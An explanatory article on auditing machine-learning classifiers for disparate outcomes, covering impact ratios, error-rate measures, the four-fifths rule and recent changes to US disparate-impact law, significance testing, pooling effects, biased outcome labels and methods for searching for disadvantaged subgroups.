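# Auditing Machine Learning Classifiers for Disparate Outcomes

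## What a disparity audit measures

A disparity audit tests whether a classifier's decisions or errors fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. A classifier is a model that puts each case into a category. Audited classifiers usually have two categories, one plainly better to be in than the other, such as interview or reject, and approve or decline. Regulators, companies, journalists and academic researchers carry out these audits. In the United States, the practice draws heavily on employment discrimination law, where agencies have compared selection rates between groups since the 1970s.

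Most classifiers reach a decision in two steps. The model turns data about a person into a score that should track how likely some outcome is, such as repaying a loan or doing a job well. Everyone whose score is at or above a threshold set by the operator then gets the favourable decision. The outcome the score should predict is called the true outcome, and an auditor may not be able to observe it. Lowering the threshold gives the favourable decision to more people who would do well and more who would not, so audits of the same model at different thresholds can produce quite different results.

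To compare groups, the auditor also needs a protected attribute and an audit set. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which the law or the auditor compares people. An audit set is the set of cases on which the auditor observes the classifier's outputs. A disparity is any measured difference between groups, regardless of its cause or legality.

### The measures, from one table

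Suppose an employer screens 300 applicants with a classifier and then, unusually, gives all of them a paid work trial, including those it rejected. The trial shows each applicant's true outcome. All the numbers are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 100 |
| Selected, passed the trial | 90 | 27 |
| Selected, failed the trial | 10 | 3 |
| Rejected, passed the trial | 30 | 13 |
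| Rejected, failed the trial | 70 | 57 |

The usual measures all follow from these counts.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | True outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 100/200 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% | None |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 30/50 = 0.60 | None |
| Demographic parity gap | – | 20 points | None |
| True positive rate | 90/120 = 75% | 27/40 = 67.5% | For everyone |
| False positive rate | 10/80 = 12.5% | 3/60 = 5% | For everyone |
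| Precision | 90/100 = 90% | 27/30 = 90% | For those selected |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' selection rates. None of these measures depends on whether the applicants were qualified for the job.

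The true positive rate is the share of capable applicants whom the classifier selected. The false positive rate is the share of incapable applicants whom it selected. Equalized odds requires both rates to match across groups, and this classifier fails that test. A capable applicant in group B has a 32.5% chance of rejection, against 25% in group A, while an incapable applicant in group A is two and a half times as likely to be selected as one in group B. Yet precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, is the same for both groups, so an employer who checked only precision would think the classifier equally reliable for both. Such conflicts between measures are generally unavoidable when groups differ in their base rates.

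The base rate is the share of a group that truly has the outcome, here 60% in group A and 40% in group B. It enters the selection rate directly:

selection rate = true positive rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Group B's selection rate is 0.675 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.30. If group B had group A's error rates, equalized odds would hold, but B's selection rate would rise only to 0.375. The impact ratio would then be 0.75, below the 0.8 that US agencies adopted as a warning threshold in 1978.

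Real employers seldom hold work trials for applicants they reject, so they learn outcomes only for the people they select. Those outcomes are enough to calculate precision but not either error rate. A lender who never learns whether declined applicants would have repaid has the same problem. Recorded outcomes can also be misleading. If supervisors marked group B's trials harshly, the group's 40% base rate partly reflects their marking.

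Seemingly minor choices about how to calculate a ratio can also change an audit's result. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out that a ratio of rejection rates differs from a ratio of selection rates. If a classifier accepts 98% of one group and 90% of another, the impact ratio is 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, yet the second group's rejection rate is five times the first's. They also criticise a common formula in computer science that divides by the majority group's selection rate, whereas the original guideline divides by the highest selection rate of any group. The two formulas give different results whenever a minority group has the highest rate.

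### What the auditor can get at

A model-agnostic audit uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs and assumes nothing about how the classifier works inside. The same procedure can therefore be applied to a credit score, a hiring model or a language model that ranks résumés, though the audit's findings still depend on what the auditor can access.

Past decision records show who applied, what was decided and perhaps what happened afterwards. The applicants are real, so the selection rates are the real rates. But the records are fixed, so the auditor can't learn directly from them what the classifier would have done with a slightly different applicant. The recorded decisions may also mix the classifier's output with a recruiter's overrides.

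An auditor who can send queries gets around both limits by submitting an input, reading the output, and resubmitting the input with one detail changed. But queries do not reveal who actually applies, so the selection rate for a thousand invented résumés is weak evidence of the rate among real applicants.

An auditor with access to the model's internals can see its weights and code, and perhaps its training data. The auditor can then check whether sex is an input, or trace which features affect the score. This can help explain a disparity, and it means the audit is no longer model-agnostic. The auditor still needs the other evidence, because a disparity depends on the applicants as well as the model. The same weights could produce an impact ratio of 0.95 in one city and 0.70 in another.

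### Disparate impact in US law

Disparate impact is the legal doctrine under which a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unjustified effect on a protected group. The Supreme Court read it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal statute on employment discrimination, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified Black applicants and employees at higher rates, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Congress added the doctrine to the statute in 1991.

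Showing a disparity is the first step in a Title VII disparate-impact case. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on law, describes the current procedure. The complaining party must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may then justify the practice as "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even if the employer does so, the complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) frames justification as a question about any screening device, including résumé scorers: "does it actually measure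 what the job requires?" Burrows formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII.

In the invented example, the complaining party would start from the 0.60 ratio. The employer would respond that nine in ten selected applicants passed the work trials. The two sides would then argue over whether another screen could find equally capable staff with a narrower gap.

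The four-fifths rule bears only on the opening step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, in which the EEOC (1978) and three other federal bodies told employers how they would judge hiring tests. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate "will generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse ...". A rate above it generally will not. The agencies attached exceptions in both directions:

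- Smaller differences may still count if they are "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's conduct put off applicants from one group disproportionately.
- Larger differences may not count if they rest on "small numbers and are not statistically significant", or if a recruiting drive has made the pool of minority or female candidates atypical.

If five of ten applicants are selected from one group and three of ten from the other, the ratio is 0.60, as in the table, but one more selection from the second group would raise it to 0.80. With 20,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.90, but the gap is 1,000 people and is very unlikely to be due to chance. For small samples, the EEOC text allows evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. The agencies also wrote that they would ordinarily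 look at the whole selection process first, and leave its components alone if the overall result showed no adverse impact. A classifier used for one stage of the screening might therefore have escaped their attention even if its own selection rates differed greatly between groups. The rule covers race, sex and ethnicity, but the Guidelines leave age and disability to other law.

According to Watkins and colleagues, failing the four-fifths rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and judges put more trust in significance tests. A statistical case also needs the right comparison population. For example, someone judging whether a Brooklyn fire service hires too few women must decide whether to compare it with Brooklyn or with all of New York City. Some plaintiffs have lost by choosing too broad a population.

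### The law since April 2025

The federal government has been withdrawing from the disparate-impact doctrine. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing all agencies to deprioritise enforcement of disparate-impact rules and to reassess pending cases that relied on them (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity*, 2025). He also told the Attorney General to repeal or amend such rules under Title VI, which bars race discrimination in federally funded programmes. Title VII still contains the doctrine, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court.

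The Justice Department has since rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations, in a rule issued in December 2025. The Education Department followed in July 2026 and will now treat a school policy's unequal effects as discrimination only if they are intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Appel (2026) reported in *FTC pares back disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission made a similar retreat in August. The commission argued that cases without discriminatory intent exceed its authority, according to the summary in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

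In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers into race-based decisions to avoid lawsuits. Its example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded a promotion exam after white candidates outperformed others. The Office therefore reads disparate impact as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. On that reading, selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and the plaintiff must prove both causation and an equally effective alternative. The opinion does not address age claims.

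Former agency leaders have disputed this. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that Supreme Court precedent lets the bans on disparate treatment and disparate impact operate side by side, and that the Office relies on a concurrence in the New Haven case that no other justice joined. Existing Title VII precedent favors their position, because the Court said in *Griggs* that a lack of discriminatory intent does not make a practice lawful. The Office's best support is a 2026 voting-rights decision, *Louisiana v. Callais*, in which the Court restricted liability for unequal results to cases with a strong inference of intent. It is unclear whether the Court will extend that restriction to employment.

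The Uniform Guidelines appear to be still in effect, though the federal government is moving to rescind them. The Office called them unconstitutional but noted that they were "still in effect today". NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the government's personnel agency removed references to them from its hiring regulations, effective 31 July. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal was under White House review. No report of a final rule had appeared by early December. Yet in June the government had renewed its approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements through June 2029 (DirectEmployers, 2026).

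Other EEOC measures would leave auditors with less data and guidance. In July, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the reports in which employers count their workforce by race and sex. Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reports that the agency voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records.

Employers still face legal risk. Private plaintiffs can sue, and the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advised employers that liability under the statute will outlast the Guidelines. States also have their own laws. California's regulations on automated decision systems in employment took effect in October 2025, and an Illinois statute barring employers from using AI with discriminatory effects took effect in January 2026. New York City separately requires bias audits of some hiring tools. The National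 Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability* reports that the April 2025 order also requires the Attorney General to consider whether federal law overrides such state rules. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that in October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a school admissions case about disparate-impact evidence, which could affect employment law too.

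### Four claims a reader may take from a report

Someone who reads an impact ratio of 0.60 may conclude that a disparity exists, that the model causes it, that it is unlawful, or that the employer could reduce it, but each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

The table shows that there is a disparity among these 300 applicants. How reliably it predicts the gap among next year's applicants depends on how many cases the auditor has and how closely the new pool resembles the old one.

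To show that a model caused a disparity, an auditor has to separate its contribution from those of the applicant pool and the people around the model. Of the 20-point gap, 12.5 points would remain if both groups had the same error rates, whichever group's rates one uses, because their base rates differ. The other 7.5 points are associated with the classifier's unequal errors. This split does not establish causation, because a recruiting drive that brought in weaker candidates from group B would change it without any change to the model.

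A court decides whether a disparity is unlawful, and its decision depends on whether the selection procedure is job-related and whether less discriminatory alternatives exist. A table of selection rates has no information about either. Watkins and colleagues attribute some of the confusion between disparity and unlawfulness to the term "disparate impact", which can refer to a body of law, a court's finding or a metric in fairness software.

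The audit describes only the screening procedure in use, so evidence about reducing the disparity would have to include results from a second procedure. That evidence should also show who gains, because the employer could bring the impact ratio to 1.00 by rejecting 40 more people from group A, without selecting any more people from group B.

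## Comparing recorded outcomes between named groups

The simplest disparity audit requires only a set of past decisions and the group each affected person belongs to. The auditor chooses the groups in advance, such as men and women, then calculates the rate of an outcome for each group and compares the rates. New York City requires this calculation for some hiring tools under Local Law 144, passed in 2021. The arithmetic takes minutes, but the auditor first has to make several choices that can change the result.

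### Choosing the decision, the people and the groups

Hiring usually has several stages, so the auditor must choose which decision to count. Suppose a classifier passes 50% of group A and 45% of group B, and recruiters then hire 40% of the remaining A applicants and 34% of the remaining B applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90 at the first stage and 0.85 at the second, both above the four-fifths threshold. But over the whole process, the employer hires 20% of group A and 15.3% of group B, a ratio of 0.77. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, warn that an audit of the model alone can't capture such effects because it covers who got a high ranking, not who got an offer. They work for Eticas.ai, which sells broader audits, but the calculation above supports their warning.

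The rates should cover the people who faced the decision. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the others. The Office of Legal Counsel recounts that the Supreme Court held this comparison was not enough and the workers had to identify the specific practice behind the gap. A table of applicants and selections at one stage comes much closer to meeting that standard.

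The auditor also has to choose the place and period the data will cover. Local Law 144 specifies neither, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect that some published audits used data from outside New York City, based on the population figures in them. They recommend using only the last 12 months of hiring relevant to New York. A longer period gives more cases but may combine the current model's results with those of an older one.

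The New York law lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, and auditors justify this by saying the numbers are too small to analyse. But 2% of 100,000 applicants is 2,000 people, which is enough to analyse, while 2% of 500 is only ten. American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 0.2% of the city's population, so audits may never report on them, however many applications a vendor processes. A minimum number of people makes more sense than a minimum percentage. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026), for example, includes a job in its analysis only if at least 30 of the applicants had reported their race.

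These comparisons depend on records that usually come from the company under audit. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators rerun a small random share of audited systems to deter false reporting. Employers may also start keeping fewer records. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the EEOC's regulatory agenda includes a proposal to stop requiring employers to keep records that allow analysis of selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. The firm advises employers to keep these records anyway, since they may need them to defend a lawsuit.

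### Separating size from chance

With the rates in hand, the auditor has to judge whether chance could explain the gap. The usual tool is the pooled two-proportion z-test. If s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, then

p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator of z is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if both groups truly had that rate, so z expresses the observed gap as a multiple of that size. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time.

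If 20 of 40 applicants are selected in one group and 15 of 40 in the other, the gap in selection rates is 0.125. The combined rate is 35/80, or 0.4375, which makes the denominator of z 0.111. So z is about 1.1, well short of significance. The table adds two larger cases.

| Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Impact ratio | z | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.45 to 1.24 |
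| 200 of 400 | 150 of 400 | 0.75 | 3.6 | 0.64 to 0.88 |
| 50,000 of 100,000 | 49,000 of 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.5 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The ratio alone does not distinguish the two smaller audits, although the gap among 80 applicants could easily be luck. The value of z depends on the number of cases as well as the size of the gap, so with the same rates, ten times as many applicants give a z about 3.2 times as large (the square root of ten). The largest audit has the highest z even though its rates differ by only one percentage point. Bommasani and colleagues therefore report adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96. Of the three audits in the table, only the one with 400 applicants per group meets both conditions.

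Even then, the auditor has not shown that the underlying ratio is below 0.8. The z-test compares the data with a world in which the groups have equal rates, and rejecting equality leaves many ratios possible. The interval in the last column makes this visible. To get it, the auditor takes the logarithm of the ratio, adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, and converts back. The standard error is approximately

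√[(1 − s₁)/(n₁s₁) + (1 − s₂)/(n₂s₂)]

For the audit with 400 applicants per group, the interval extends up to 0.88. For the employer from the previous section, who selected 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B, z is 3.3 and the interval is 0.43 to 0.83. These data are strong evidence of a disparity, but the interval includes ratios slightly above 0.8, which would pass the four-fifths rule.

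An auditor can calculate selection rates for the applicants in the records without statistical uncertainty. If an employer selected 15 of 40 women last year, its selection rate for women that year was 37.5%. A significance test matters when the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about the process that produced the decisions, or about next year's applicants.

The z-test also relies on an approximation that becomes poor with small counts, where statisticians often prefer Fisher's exact test. The choice of test can decide a dispute. Watkins and colleagues cite *Stevenson v. City and County of San Francisco* (2016), in which one expert used Fisher's test and found no significant disparity, while the other used a chi-squared test and found one. For two groups, the standard chi-squared test is equivalent to the z-test. An auditor can avoid suspicion of picking a test for its result by choosing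 it before seeing the data. An auditor who compares many groups also needs to correct for the number of tests, because some gaps will look significant by chance.

### Pooling jobs can hide a disparity

Suppose a vendor's classifiers screen applicants for two jobs.

| | Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Impact ratio | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 560 of 800 (70%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 0.71 | Group 2 |
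| Job B | 60 of 200 (30%) | 400 of 800 (50%) | 0.60 | Group 1 |
| Both jobs | 620 of 1,000 (62%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.81 | Group 2 |

In each job, the ratio is well below 0.8 and the gap is far too large to attribute to chance. But the combined ratio passes the four-fifths rule, because the disparity against group 1 in job B offsets much of the disparity against group 2 in job A. The pooled z is 5.4, so a significance test would still detect a difference, but it would not show the auditor the disparity against group 1 in job B.

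Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job. Suppose one job accepts 60% of applicants from each group and another accepts 20% from each, so both jobs have a ratio of 1.00. If 800 people from group 1 apply for the first job and 200 for the second, and the numbers are reversed for group 2, the pooled selection rates are 52% and 28%, a ratio of 0.54, even though neither classifier treats the groups differently. An auditor might still investigate, for example, whether the employer steered group 2 towards the second job, but changing the classifiers would be the wrong response.

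Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should measure each position separately rather than pool the results, because the US guidelines apply job by job. They give the example of a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses but selects men and women at the same overall rate. In their study of the hiring vendor pymetrics, every pooled ratio was above 0.8, but about 11% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants. They add that New York City's guidance does not address the difference between pooled and position-level ratios.

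Separating the jobs leaves fewer people in each table and widens the intervals. An auditor can publish both the separate and pooled results. If only the pooled ratio appears, a reader can't tell whether the disparity was similar across jobs or ran in opposite directions.

### The group table

The auditor usually reports the results in a group table, which lists the rates for each group and often each rate's ratio to that of a reference group. Aequitas, an open-source audit toolkit, produces tables of this kind for several measures at once. Its documentation treats a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as a pass. Applied to the employer's 300 applicants, with group A as the reference, that rule gives these results:

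| Measure | Group A | Group B | B divided by A | Between 0.8 and 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | No |
| Capable applicants selected | 75% | 67.5% | 0.90 | Yes |
| Capable applicants rejected | 25% | 32.5% | 1.30 | No |
| Incapable applicants selected | 12.5% | 5% | 0.40 | No |
| Precision | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | Yes |

The two rows for capable applicants contain the same information, since every capable applicant is either selected or rejected, but one row passes and the other fails. Ratios are especially volatile when the rates are small. False positive rates of 1% and 1.3% would fail this rule with a gap of 0.3 percentage points, while rates of 40% and 48% would pass with a gap of eight. Readers therefore need the rates as well as the ratios. They also need the counts, to tell whether a ratio of 0.60 comes from 20 applicants or 20,000.

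### What the four-fifths rule is good for

Watkins and colleagues object strongly to such passes and fails. They trace how computer scientists turned the four-fifths rule into a general fairness metric called "disparate impact". Under the guideline, a low ratio is only evidence, but under the definition that Michael Feldman and four colleagues published in 2015, it is disparate impact in itself. Their definition covers any yes-or-no prediction, with hiring as an example, and omits the guideline's exceptions. Toolkits then spread the threshold. The Aequitas documentation also applies its pass range to error rates, although the guideline concerns only selection rates.

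Some users apply the threshold even when their toolkit doesn't suggest it. Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit suggests no cut-off, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who looked for one, saw 0.8 in IBM's competing toolkit, and used that. They worry that users will mistake a passing ratio for legal protection, or reduce fairness to adjusting the data until the ratio passes.

The paper is right that the ratio alone can't decide a legal case, but it doesn't discuss how regulators use the rule in enforcement. It therefore doesn't settle whether the rule helps decide which cases deserve a closer look.

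There is a decent case for keeping it for that purpose. The ratio measures the size of a gap, which a significance test on a huge dataset does not. A threshold fixed in advance also stops an auditor from deciding afterwards that a 25% shortfall is small. An auditor can compute the impact ratio continuously on a deployed system, because it requires no information about who was truly qualified. For that reason, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino understand New York's choice of it, though they think it is misleading as a sole measure of fairness.

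The impact ratio is unreliable for small groups. If two groups of 40 have the same true selection rate of 50%, the ratio will fall below 0.8 by chance in roughly 30% of audits. With 400 in each group, this happens in fewer than one audit in 500. Combining the ratio with a significance test removes most of these false alarms, but with few applicants it will also miss many real disparities.

Passing the screen is weak evidence of fairness. An employer could choose carefully among group A's applicants and pick the same proportion of group B's at random. The impact ratio would be 1.00 even though capable people in group B would lose out to less capable ones, so an auditor would need recorded outcomes to detect the problem.

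The 0.8 threshold is a convention, and it would work much the same as a screen if the EEOC withdrew the Guidelines. Ogletree Deakins notes that, according to the EEOC's summary of the plan, the withdrawal would not affect other agencies' use of the Guidelines. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that in New York City, a ratio outside the four-fifths range leads to no action.

### Missing and biased outcomes

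Suppose the employer with 300 applicants had given work trials only to the 130 it selected, so that it had no outcomes for the rest. Group A's true positive rate would be 90 divided by the sum of 90 and the number of capable people among the 100 it rejected. That number could be anything from 0 to 100, so the rate could be anything from 47% to 100%. For group B, the range is 28% to 100%. The records would be compatible with a large gap in favor of either group.

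Auditors sometimes avoid the problem by using only the cases with recorded outcomes. If the employer tested a replacement classifier on the 130 people it had selected, it would get error rates for both groups, but only for people the old classifier had approved. The new classifier might do badly on the kinds of applicants the old one always rejected, and the audit set would contain none of them.

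A better solution is to collect outcomes for a random sample of rejected applicants. If the employer gave trials to 30 of the 100 rejected applicants in group A and nine passed, it could estimate that 30 of the 100 were capable, which puts the true positive rate at about 75%. This costs money and, in lending, means approving some loans that the lender expects to lose money on.

Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. Suppose supervisors failed 20 capable people from group B in the work trials, all of whom the classifier had rejected. The classifier would appear to have selected 27 of 40 capable applicants from group B (67.5%), when it actually selected 27 of 60 (45%). Compared with group A's 75%, the audit would report a gap of 7.5 percentage points instead of the real 30.

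More data will not help, because the supervisors would mark additional people in the same way. A classifier that reproduced their marks exactly would make no recorded errors in either group, so it would satisfy equalized odds. But it would select 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and a comparison of selection rates would reveal this disparity because it doesn't use the marks. This is a good reason to report selection rates even when outcomes are available.

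Some outcomes hardly measure performance. The pymetrics models used current employees as examples of success, according to Bommasani and colleagues, so the label partly reflected whom each employer had hired before. An auditor who treated such a label as the truth would be checking the classifier against past hiring decisions.

### Unequal error rates from equal treatment

Error rates can differ between groups even when the recorded outcomes are complete and correct and the classifier applies the same standard to everyone. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, and its estimates are accurate for both groups. Each group has 100 applicants, and the lender approves 50 of them.

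| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of repaying, 50 approved applicants | 90% each | 60% each |
| Chance of repaying, 50 declined applicants | 10% each | 40% each |
| Would repay, all applicants | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| True positive rate | 45/50 = 90% | 30/50 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 5/50 = 10% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Precision | 45/50 = 90% | 30/50 = 60% |

The groups have the same selection rate, base rate and threshold. But the lender declines 40% of the people in group 2 who would have repaid, compared with 10% in group 1. The difference comes entirely from how risk is spread within each group. Most people in group 1 have a risk well above or below the threshold, while everyone in group 2 is close to it.

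Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. A lender's standard is revealed by how it treats marginal applicants, those right at the threshold, but an error rate also includes people far from it. Two groups can therefore have different error rates under the same standard, or matching rates under different standards. Suppose a loan officer approves 30 people from group 1 with a 90% chance of repaying and 30 with a 60% chance. From group 2, the officer approves 40 people with a 75% chance and declines 40 with a 65% chance. Precision is 75% for both groups, but the officer has turned down people in group 2 who were better risks than half the people approved in group 1.

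Unequal error rates can be harmful even when the threshold is the same. The lender's estimates for group 2 may cluster around the middle because the lender has little useful information about those applicants, perhaps due to short credit histories. Creditworthy people in group 2 are then harmed by this lack of information, which better data could reduce. Using the existing data to equalize the error rates would require making worse decisions about group 1.

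An auditor who has the scores as well as the decisions can see each group's threshold and check whether applicants with the same score repay equally often in both groups. If applicants with a score of 60% repay 60% of the time in group 1 and 75% of the time in group 2, the lender is underrating group 2, and a common threshold holds group 2 to a stricter standard. This check still requires repayment records, which the lender has only for the people it approved.

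## Searching for disadvantaged subgroups

A group table can miss a severe disparity if the auditor checks one attribute at a time. Suppose an employer's classifier screens 400 applicants, selects every Black man and every white woman, and rejects everyone else.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 50% |
| White applicants | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50% |
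| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can have an impact ratio of 1.00 by race and by sex, yet never select Black women or white men. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call this pattern fairness gerrymandering. It need not be deliberate, since they found less extreme cases in classifiers trained on real data with standard methods.

Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, describe *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women challenged the company's seniority system. The court would not let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, partly because the judge feared that protected classes would multiply. Auditors have a similar concern because the number of possible subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

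### Measuring the worst subgroup

Kearns and colleagues score a subgroup by multiplying its share of the population by the gap between its selection rate and the overall rate. Black women make up a quarter of the applicants and have a selection rate of 0 against 50% overall, so their score is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A classifier satisfies the fairness condition if no subgroup scores above a limit chosen in advance. The same formula works for false positive rates, except that the subgroup's share counts only members whose true outcome is negative.

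Multiplying a subgroup's gap in selection rate by its size stops the search from returning groups too small to give reliable rates. It can also rank severe harm to a small group below a slight disadvantage spread over a large one. If the overall selection rate is 50%, a subgroup with 1% of the applicants and no selections scores 0.005, the same as a subgroup with half the applicants and a 49% selection rate. Auditors should therefore report the size and the gap alongside the product.

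The score also doesn't distinguish favoured groups from disadvantaged ones, so all four cells in the table get 0.125, including the two whose members were all selected. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) uses a signed difference instead, on the grounds that an audit should identify who is favoured.

The auditor has to restrict what counts as a subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. One option is to allow only combinations of attribute values, such as women over 50. Another is to allow halfspaces, each of which contains everyone whose weighted sum of attributes exceeds some threshold. Even simple descriptions leave many subgroups to search. With four attributes of five values each, there are nearly a million if any set of values is allowed for each attribute.

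### Why the search is hard

Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a disadvantaged subgroup is equivalent to a known problem in learning theory. Suppose a classifier selects half of all applicants, and let a subgroup have population share α and a selection rate β below average. Now use the subgroup to guess the classifier's decisions, guessing "rejected" for its members and "selected" for everyone else. The share of correct guesses is

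1/2 + 2αβ

When the subgroup is Black women, the guesses in the example are 75% accurate, because they are wrong only for white men. The higher a subgroup's score αβ, the better membership in it predicts the decisions, so an auditor can find the worst subgroup by finding the best predictor.

Agnostic learning means finding the best predictor in a fixed class of simple rules, without assuming that any of them is accurate. The weak version requires only a rule that beats guessing by some margin whenever a good enough rule exists. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can always do this in polynomial time, even for simple combinations of attributes or for halfspaces. Because finding a disadvantaged subgroup is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, no efficient algorithm can always do that either.

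This result concerns the worst case. Logistic regression, boosting and other common learning algorithms often find good rules on real data despite similar hardness results, and the equivalence applies to each dataset separately. An auditor can train such an algorithm to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes, then use the fitted rule to define a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues did this with linear regression on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. Multiaccuracy, a method for repairing classifiers, uses the same kind of search.

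A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Hsu and colleagues object that linear regression has no guarantee here, even in principle, and the four-cell example supports their objection. A linear regression of the decision on race and sex would give both a coefficient of zero, because neither predicts the decision by itself, so the auditor would find no subgroup. Adding a term for the combination of race and sex would fix this, but 18 attributes have 153 possible pairs, and some patterns involve three or more attributes.

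Mixed-integer optimisation solvers offer a more systematic search, and *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) applies them to subgroup fairness. But Hsu and colleagues warn that fast solvers are prone to numerical errors and use complicated shortcuts to discard candidates, so if a solver finds no disadvantaged subgroup, an auditor can't take that as proof that none exists.

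Hsu and colleagues also showed that the search gets easier when the attributes follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and every candidate halfspace contains exactly half the population. In that case, their algorithm finds a subgroup whose gap is within any chosen error of the largest. It runs in time polynomial in the number of attributes, although a smaller error makes it much slower. They prove that when halfspaces can be any size, even with Gaussian attributes, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a subgroup with even a modest fraction of the worst disparity, assuming that a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as experts believe. Telling whether an unfair subgroup exists is also hard.

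The positive result is of little direct use to most auditors, because race and sex do not follow a bell curve and a disadvantaged subgroup usually contains far fewer than half the applicants. Most don't need it anyway, because race, sex and age band together produce only a few dozen subgroups, and a computer can check them all. Searching becomes computationally difficult when there are many more attributes.

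### Growing a tree of subgroups

*FairTest* (Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2015) is a tool that finds subgroups with short descriptions. It starts with the whole population and tries splitting it by each available attribute, such as state or race. For each split, it measures how strongly the protected attribute is associated with the classifier's output within each part. It keeps the split with the highest average association and repeats the process inside each part. A branch ends when no split strengthens the association, the description gets too long, or a part has fewer than about 100 people.

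The authors tried it on a simulation of an online pricing scheme used by the retailer Staples, which gave discounts to customers near a competitor's shop. The customers came from US census data, and income was the protected attribute. The start of the report looked roughly like this:

| Population | People | Charged the high price, income below $50,000 | Charged the high price, income of $50,000 or more |
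|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 494,436 | 6% | 6% |
| White people in California | 23,532 | 8% | 4% |
| Black men in New York | 2,198 | 4% | 1% |

The national figures show almost no disparity, despite clear disparities in the two subgroups. FairTest found 224 candidate subgroups in one half of the data and tested them on the other half, correcting for the number of tests. Of these, 100 remained significant. The final report listed only 21, because the tool omits a subgroup unless its disparity is stronger than those of the larger groups containing it.

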